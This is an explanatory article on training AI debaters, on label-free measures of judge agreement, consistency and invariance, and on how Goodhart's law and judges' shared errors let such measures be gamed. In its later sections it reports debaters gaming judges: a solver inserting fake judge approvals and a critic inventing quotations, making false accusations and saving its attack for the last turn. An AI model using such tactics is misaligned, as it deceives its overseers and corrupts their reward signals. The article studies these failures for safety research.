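# Training AI debaters on agreement, consistency and invariance: how measures without an answer key are gamed

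## Debate training, measures without an answer key, and Goodhart's law

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI. Two models argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions too complicated for a person to judge unaided. They hoped each debater would expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

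Researchers can test that hope wherever they already know the right answers. Questions of value, policy or strategy have no such answer key, so researchers instead measure whether judges agree with one another, whether the verdict repeats, and whether it stays the same when the speaking order or wording changes. These measures are easy to collect and often informative, but a developer can also train a model to score higher on them. When the scores rise in ways that do not serve the purpose behind the measures, researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking.

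### The debate game

In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each benefits from pointing out what the other got wrong or left out.

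Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now choose better, after hearing only one of many possible lines of argument. Whether debate works in general depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

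Reinforcement learning turns the debate game into a training method. The model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In debate the reward comes from the verdict, so training reinforces the kinds of argument that won. Usually a single model plays both debaters. This is called self-play, and it keeps the opponents evenly matched as they improve.

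In a Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) had one debater solve a mathematics problem and the other criticise the solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged each exchange by voting eight times. The solver's reward was its vote share *r*, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum.

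The judge is this loop's only connection to the truth. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises earlier theory for treating the judge as known and analysing only the game between the debaters, while neglecting what a model learns from a long series of verdicts. It shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in learning.

### Three measures that need no answer key

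Suppose two models debate whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre at rush hour. Some of their claims can be checked, such as how much traffic fell in cities that introduced a charge. But one debater will argue that cleaner air and faster buses justify the fee, and the other that the fee falls hardest on low-paid shift workers who live beyond the bus network. Two people can accept every traffic figure and still vote differently because they disagree about how to weigh those workers against the other residents, so there is no answer key for the verdict.

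Some controversial topics do have an answer key. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates on contested statements about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles, so they could report how often judges were right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used moral dilemmas and disputed opinion questions, which had no answer key. They could not compute accuracy, so they reported how often each debater won and how another model rated its arguments.

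Label-free measures, meaning scores that need no answer key, fall into three families.

*Judge consensus* is how far judges agree with one another, whichever side they favour. If *k* of *n* judges vote for the charge, one way to compute it is the share of all pairs of judges who voted alike:

consensus = [*k*(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Consensus is 32/56, or about 0.57, whether six of eight judges vote for the charge or six vote against it, although the vote share for the charge is 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Rewarding vote share therefore gives a debater an incentive to win, while rewarding consensus gives it the same reward for a large win as for an equally large loss.

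Some agreement arises by chance, and statisticians often correct for it with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models comparing pairs of good answers agreed 76% of the time. Their kappa was only 0.51, because judges voting independently at the same rates would have agreed on about half the pairs.

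*Verdict consistency* is how often repeated runs on the same question end in the same answer. For *N* runs it is the count of the commonest outcome divided by *N*:

consistency = max(*n*_A, *n*_B, *n*_tie) / *N*

Yagubyan reports the complement of this figure, the flip rate. It averaged 13.6% over fifty repeated comparisons per question, but many questions never flipped, while 28% had a flip rate above 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the flip rate reflects any effect of order as well as chance. In debate, researchers can either ask the judge again about one fixed transcript or rerun the whole debate, and only rerunning the debate captures variation in the arguments.

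*Invariance* is whether the verdict stays the same when something changes that should not matter. The simplest version presents each of *N* cases in both orders and counts how often the outcome is unchanged, a formula that *EmoPrefer* (2025) uses under the name of swap consistency:

invariance = (number of cases with the same outcome in both orders) / *N*

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent judgments in 25% of cases for the best model and 76% for the worst. Other versions of the test reword the question or exchange the debaters' sides. When the debaters exchange sides, "the same verdict" means that the same *answer* wins, so the winning debater has to change. If one debater wins from both sides, the judge is responding to the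 debater's skill and giving little weight to the policy.

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. One who always votes for whoever speaks first has perfect verdict consistency and no invariance to speaking order. A panel can also score perfectly on all three measures when the debate has no effect on its verdict. If all its members favour the road charge before the debate starts and pay no attention to it, they will agree with one another, repeat their own verdicts, and be unmoved by order or wording.

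### What a good verdict would be

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something else, the target. For a mathematics problem, the target is the right answer. The target is harder to state for the road charge, and much of the later argument about gaming depends on how we state it.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that the right answer to aim for is the one people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The article concedes that it is unclear whether this notion is well defined for actual people. A more modest standard avoids this idealisation and requires only that the judge heard the considerations that matter, understood them, and decided because of them. A judge who meets this standard should tend to find the right answer if there is one,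 and the standard still separates considered verdicts from careless ones if there is not.

Neither version implies that judges will agree. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects disagreement between people and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium. It proposes that an AI system respond by choosing an action that is reasonable either way, or by returning the question to people for more deliberation. If such disagreement does persist, a well-argued debate about the road charge might properly end in a five-to-three split, and a training method that pushes every such split towards eight to nothing removes information.

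Some theorists of deliberative democracy, among them the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, hold that a public decision draws its authority from the agreement that free and equal people could reach by exchanging reasons. For them, agreement is itself the aim, so judge consensus looks much closer to the target than to a proxy. Debaters and developers could still game it, because on this view the worth of an agreement depends on how people reached it, and the formula counts only votes. A debater could produce agreement by leaving out the objection that would have divided the judges, or by speaking so vaguely that each judge hears their own opinion confirmed. A developer could produce it faster by choosing judges who think alike. One rough test is whether the agreement would last if the judges learned what the debate had left out. AI judges raise a more basic problem, since eight votes from one model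 are hardly an agreement among the people who would pay the charge.

### From measuring to training

Label-free measures can work well when used only for measurement. Feng and colleagues built a test suite called SAGE, which uses no human labels and scores judges on whether their preferences stay stable when the order of the options is swapped and whether those preferences form a coherent ranking. Across thirteen models, SAGE scores had rank correlations of about 0.8 and nearly 0.9 with results on two benchmarks that do have labels. For someone who knew nothing else about these models, choosing the most consistent one would be a reasonable way to pick a reliable judge.

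Agreement between judges gives a weaker signal. People who compare AI systems without human labels often repeat the comparison with a judge from a second company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this practice. Conclusions that two judges agreed on matched human preferences ten percentage points more often, but the gain came from filtering out one poor judge. The judges also disagreed with the human vote on the same items far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Han and Kim caution that, with one human vote per item, they cannot tell whether the judges share a bias or the voter had unusual preferences.

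These findings concern measures that nobody was trying to raise. SAGE was new, so no developer had optimised a model for it, and its correlations come from comparing thirteen different models. Training instead searches a single model's possible outputs for those that score highest, and a correlation across models doesn't guarantee what that search will find.

The original proposal used the same ideas as safeguards. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges to correct for individual bias, and holding each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, to cancel the advantage of going first. Debaters were still rewarded for winning the argument. Rewarding them for the agreement or stability itself goes further, and the usual warning against it is Goodhart's law.

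Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the law and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" here means the proxy that people aim at.) The law leaves open how bad the result will be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is *very* wrong. Judges who make only small mistakes are a much safer source of reward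 than judges who are usually accurate but are completely fooled by a few rare arguments.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

The *regressional* type can occur without any misbehaviour. The proxy equals the target plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for favourable noise. If we pick the debate with the highest consensus out of a hundred, its score will partly reflect a panel that happened to vote alike.

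In the *extremal* type, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. A lopsided vote may usually indicate a strong case, but a unanimous vote on the road charge may indicate that neither debater mentioned who pays.

The *causal* type arises when someone intervenes on the proxy but leaves the target unchanged, as when a teacher improves results by altering the marks. If a developer removes the randomness from a judge model's sampling, its verdicts will repeat more often, but its understanding of the debate will not improve.

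The *adversarial* type involves another agent with its own aims. A debater rewarded for votes may discover a phrase that makes the judge model vote for it regardless of the argument. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the case where the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. They compare it to the story, possibly apocryphal, that people in colonial India bred cobras because the authorities paid a bounty for dead ones. The reward in reinforcement learning is an incentive of this kind.

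The types often occur together, and a real case can be hard to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers without adding information. The failure is causal if the model drifts into it and adversarial if the model exploits the judge's preference for length. According to the paper, models at the time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and its findings might not hold once that changed. By 2026 Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's word count, because without a limit the critiques grew long and won on almost every problem.

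### Why the experiments use mathematics and code

Each of these failures looks like success to anyone who can see only the proxy. In the comparison condition of the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained without an opponent earned steadily more reward from the judge, while the accuracy of its solutions rose and then fell. The judge's verdicts also drifted away from the true answers. The researchers knew this because they had an answer key, which they kept out of debate training and used only for measurement. Without it, they would have seen only the rising reward, and could not have known when accuracy peaked, which was the best time to stop training.

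This explains why researchers test debate on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need debate, but they study competition-style mathematics. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, followed that approach with a hundred true-or-false pairs about obscure technologies. Because they had labels, they could see that when similar AI judges deliberated together, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one.

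In their earlier study of moral questions, the models did better with the judge when they defended positions they already held. But when another model compared the quality of their arguments directly, it judged the ones they had written against their own positions to be better. The two measures disagree, and there is no answer key to show which one deserves more trust.

How far lessons from mathematics carry over is uncertain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate on code and logic puzzles helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong. They decline to extend the result to fuzzier questions without further validation, and for the road charge one could not even check whether their condition holds. Wei Dai raised the same objection to theoretical work in a comment on Irving (2025),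 *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He asked how anyone could verify an assumed limit on human error by experiment when many of the questions people would put to the judge have no source of ground truth.

Some tasks that look entirely checkable are only partly so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, gives the example of a coding agent. Automatic tests can establish that its program runs correctly, but people also want code that others can maintain, and they want the agent not to have subverted their intentions to pass the tests. The tests can't establish either of these, so the reward for them has to come from a judge.

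## Why agreement among judges can rise while correctness does not

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and see whether they agree. The classic argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 when a majority is more accurate than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge has the same chance, above one half, of picking the right one. Suppose also that the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

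Under the same assumptions we can work out what a particular vote is worth. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula. If *d* is the margin between the two sides, then

probability that the majority is right = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*]

With *p* = 0.7, a five-to-three majority is right about 85% of the time, and a unanimous panel of eight is right about 99.9% of the time. A developer who trusts this arithmetic has reason to want unanimous panels.

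Debate makes independence hard to achieve, because all the judges read the same transcript. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. Across many debates, judges' errors are not independent, because some transcripts mislead most of the judges who read them. If we look at just one of these misleading transcripts, the remaining differences between judges are accidental, which restores independence. But each judge is then more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely.

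Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes, using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent votes. The number describes how precise the average vote is and does not directly predict the majority's accuracy. For that, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for voters whose errors partly depend on one hidden common factor. If that factor accounts for 40% of the variation behind the errors and each voter is right 70% of the time, its formula implies that even an unlimited panel will be wrong about 20% of the time.

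### Selecting arguments when judges share a bias

These results concern judges voting on questions that nobody chose with the judges in mind. Training instead selects the arguments that judges liked, and a small model shows the effect. Give each argument a score with three parts:

score = *q* + *b* + (ε₁ + … + ε*ₙ*)/*n*

Here *q* is the argument's soundness, which is the target, and *b* is its appeal to a bias that all the judges share, such as a weakness for confident statistics. Each ε is one judge's private noise, and the panel averages the noise of its *n* members. Let *q*, *b* and every ε be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 for *q*, 1 for *b* and 4 for each ε.

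Now a debater drafts 16 arguments and submits the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute and that researchers have also tried on debate. We can find the expected soundness of the submitted argument in three steps.

1. Averaging *n* independent noises divides their variance by *n*, so the variance of the score is *V* = 2 + 4/*n*. That is 6 for one judge, 2.16 for 25 judges, and just above 2 for a very large panel.
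2. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.77√*V*.
3. Each part contributes to that score in proportion to its variance. Soundness has variance 1, so it contributes a fraction 1/*V*, and its expected value is 1.77/√*V*.

The expected soundness is therefore about 0.72 with one judge, 1.20 with 25, and at most 1.25 however many judges there are. If the debater could select on soundness directly, the expected soundness would be 1.77.

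The larger panel raises expected soundness from 0.72 to 1.20 and then towards 1.25, but it raises expected appeal to bias by the same amounts, because the two have the same variance. Adding judges removes only the independent noise. Every judge responds to the sum *q* + *b*, so averaging cannot separate soundness from appeal to bias.

Agreement cannot separate soundness from bias either. Suppose each judge votes for the debater whenever their own score for the argument is above zero. With a very large panel, the winning argument has *q* + *b* of about 2.5 on average, and an argument at that level gets 89% of the votes. It would get the same 89% if its soundness were only average and the entire 2.5 came from bias.

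In this version of the model, soundness still rises with the score, although by less than the score does. That can change if making an argument more appealing makes it less sound. For example, a debater with a word limit who adds a moving anecdote may have to drop the objection that matters. If *b* has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.8 with soundness, the highest-scoring of 16 arguments has an expected soundness of −0.44 with one judge, which is worse than an argument picked at random. With a very large panel it is −0.79. Adding judges does harm here because selection favours less sound arguments, and reducing the noise strengthens that selection.

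### Heavy-tailed error

Soundness can also stop rising when it is independent of the bias, if the bias has a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as true value plus error and considers only outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of these outcomes falls back to what it would be with no selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit.

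A very high score usually requires a good deal of true value if the error is light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed, the score most likely comes from one enormous error, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the true value.

A crude example shows the effect when search is finite. Suppose the judges' only shared bias is a liking for one phrase. The phrase appears in one in a thousand arguments and adds 10 to every judge's score. Soundness still has variance 1, and the panel is large enough that its noise averages out.

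- The best of 100 arguments has an expected score of 3.2 and an expected soundness of 2.3.
- The best of 1,000 has an expected score of 7.7 and an expected soundness of 1.4.
- The best of 3,000 has an expected score of 10.4 and an expected soundness of 0.9.

A longer search is more likely to find the phrase that sways the judges, and even a weak argument wins if it contains that phrase. Eventually the search finds many arguments with the phrase, and the sounder ones among them are again more likely to win. But if the persuasive power of phrases has a true heavy tail, there is always a more powerful phrase to find, so soundness never recovers.

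Whether real judges have such heavy tails is an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict what people will prefer. They sampled scores and ran an optimiser to look for extreme ones, and most results pointed to light tails. They add that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. A debater's vote share is bounded, which rules out a runaway score, but an argument that wins every vote because of a phrase it contains still scores higher than a sound one that wins nine votes in ten.

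Their two selection theorems also assume that error is independent of true value, an assumption they think is false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption and gives an example with heavy-tailed error in which further optimisation lowers the true value.

### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known experimental curves of a proxy rising while its target falls come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They optimised answers against these proxies, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

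The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and then declined. For best-of-N it followed the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would produce. The constant α sets the initial gain, β sets how quickly it erodes, and the peak comes at *d* = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had higher peaks.

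The paper attributes most of the decline in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation pushes answers outside the proxy's training range. It points out that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, since the gold score would then always rise with the proxy.

More training data delays the problem, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score before the decline grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy feedback to pick the best of a series of draws from a normal distribution, which is close to the model of the 16 arguments.

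In both experiments, though, the gold model supplied the labels and was also the target, so more data could only bring the proxy closer to the target. If judges with a shared bias supplied the labels, more data would train the proxy to predict soundness plus that bias more precisely.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how much models' errors overlap, at least on questions with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different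 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They measured how much more often two models gave the same answer than their accuracies alone would produce, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

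They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake. A debater in training can then earn reward by learning the judge's mistakes.

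Several newer studies use the errors that judges share to estimate a panel's effective votes, the number of independent judges it is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

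| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, model and prompt combinations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, trading calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

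In the model of the 16 arguments, two judges' errors have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which puts their shared bias at the low end of what researchers have found. The comparison is loose because the model uses continuous scores, while the studies count right and wrong answers.

In Kohli's results, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so some of these apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would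 be worth four to six independent votes, which is better than the model judges.

Choosing better judges does not solve the problem. The three frontier models tested by Hossain and colleagues were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its majority accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. A developer may therefore have to trade a panel's independence against its accuracy.

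All these studies used fixed items that nobody had optimised against the judges. They show that judges share many errors, but not how easily a debater could find and exploit them. Some shared errors may reflect missing knowledge, which gives a debater less to exploit than a shared taste does. Researchers have tried similar remedies on reward models by training against several at once.

### Judges on questions without a consensus

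Nobody can calculate an error correlation for questions of value, but researchers can check whether model judges take sides where people are divided. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues built the No-Consensus Benchmark for this purpose in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025). It contains ten sets of questions, ranging from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had data on human answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

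Five models each answered questions directly, judged pairs of opposing answers, and judged debates between two copies of a model. They could choose a neutral answer or a tie in every role. When they answered controversial questions directly, the models were mostly neutral. Their rate of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they judged pairs of answers to the same questions, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged debates, than when they answered directly.

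One of two opposing arguments may be better, so a judge that picks a winner is not necessarily biased. Radharapu and colleagues therefore changed the debaters while keeping the judge the same. GPT-4o declared a tie in 33–40% of debates whichever model was arguing, and a small Llama model did so in 62–65%. The researchers conclude that judges tend to keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. If so, the judges are giving prior-only verdicts, the ones they would have given without hearing the debate. The tie rates are not enough to show this, because two sets of debates can have the same number of ties but different winners.

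Judges with different political leanings may still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because they spanned the range of leanings among the models it tested, with Grok on the right, GPT on the left and Claude near the centre. They agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. As a check, the judges also scored three prepared responses on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-leaning response averaged 50 and the right-leaning one −62, but the balanced one averaged 15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. The judges may share a skewed idea of the centre, or the balanced response may really have leaned left, and their agreement is equally consistent with both explanations.

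## Training debaters to win judges' votes

The judges in those studies marked text that nobody had written to win their votes, whereas debate training reinforces whatever won votes before. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), was an early attempt at this with language models. It used two-choice reading questions and made each debater defend the wrong answer half the time. It trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse outputs. The judge became more accurate, but the debaters were assigned their answers, so the experiment could not show how training to win votes affects the answers a model chooses for itself.

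### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its answer. They used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

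The solver trained under three conditions. In two, alone and against a critic, its reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. In the third, it earned 1 for an answer that matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. This third condition gives a rough ceiling for what any judge could achieve.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines four counts: right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

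MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose votes have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the solver then becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.29, while the share of solutions accepted rises from 75% to 94%.

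The lone solver showed this pattern, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the coefficient held steady for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the lone solver's peak.

The two-point gain is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs of the lone solver and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, but had only one run with true answers. They calculated a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but note that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the absence of a decline more important than the higher peak.

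The critic may not be the only cause of the delay in gaming. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may have postponed gaming by itself.

### What the solver and the critic learned

The lone solver learned to impersonate the judge by inserting passages in which an imaginary judge or critic approved the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

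In one published transcript, for example, the solver had to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. A boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. She has typed letter 8 before lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type it after some of the older letters. The solver padded its solution with remarks from an imaginary critic and judge, such as "Correct. Easy win", and the real judge accepted the answer.

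The solver did not develop this impersonation when it faced a critic, although the shortcuts remained. The critic's most useful habit was pointing out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, the solver minimised an expression by setting a quantity to a bound it can never reach. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer. The critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which occasionally won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. When it invented a contradiction in a correct solution about geometric sequences, the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

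The critic learned to quibble even though its default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. It earned reward only when the solver lost votes, and that incentive outweighed the prompt.

Training to win judges' votes can also correct a bad instruction. When the researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Apparently, it was easier to win by solving the problem than by hiding an error. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model can unlearn a prompt more easily than a habit acquired in training.

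They also noticed that a solver trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones, while the gap was much smaller for a solver rewarded by a judge. This is probably because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a trick that wins votes on a few questions could spread to many others, perhaps including questions like the road charge.

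### Word limits and the last word

Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that debate did not work until they limited the critic's word count. Without a limit, the judge's preference for length let the critic dominate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They then tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the critic went over. All three limits kept training stable, but at 150 words the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate. The researchers conclude that debate training probably leads the players to game the judge unless its designers restrict them.

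Part of the critic's advantage comes from speaking second. It can fit its attack to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for every attack. This asymmetry is partly deliberate, since it forces the solver to write solutions that withstand criticism. But when a judge is easy to impress, the critic can win without a good objection.

In a concurrent experiment, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated easier competition problems before a small Llama judge. The solver's accuracy improved during training, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training,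 which left little room for either debater to improve at the mathematics. They think this is why the experimenters had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning.

A word limit tight enough to prevent bluster may also rule out subtle objections, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. This would probably matter more for the road charge than for algebra. A critic can point out a faulty algebraic step in one sentence, but needs more room to explain how a charge would affect shift workers and what the city could do about it.

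### Weaker judges and remedies that failed

To see how much depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The lone solver gamed this weakened judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the normal judge with a critic alone. Debate trains two players with or without the reply, so the worry about learning rates applies less when comparing these two versions.

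The debaters behaved worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. The solver also used capitals in its replies and accused the critic. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read the full exchange. The researchers see this as tentative support for extra turns, but say the debaters did not behave as they had hoped. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

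Several simpler remedies failed:

- Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster gaming than judging one at a time. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness.
- Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its later decline was steeper. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.
- Debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic who did not learn, did no better than the lone solver in preliminary runs.

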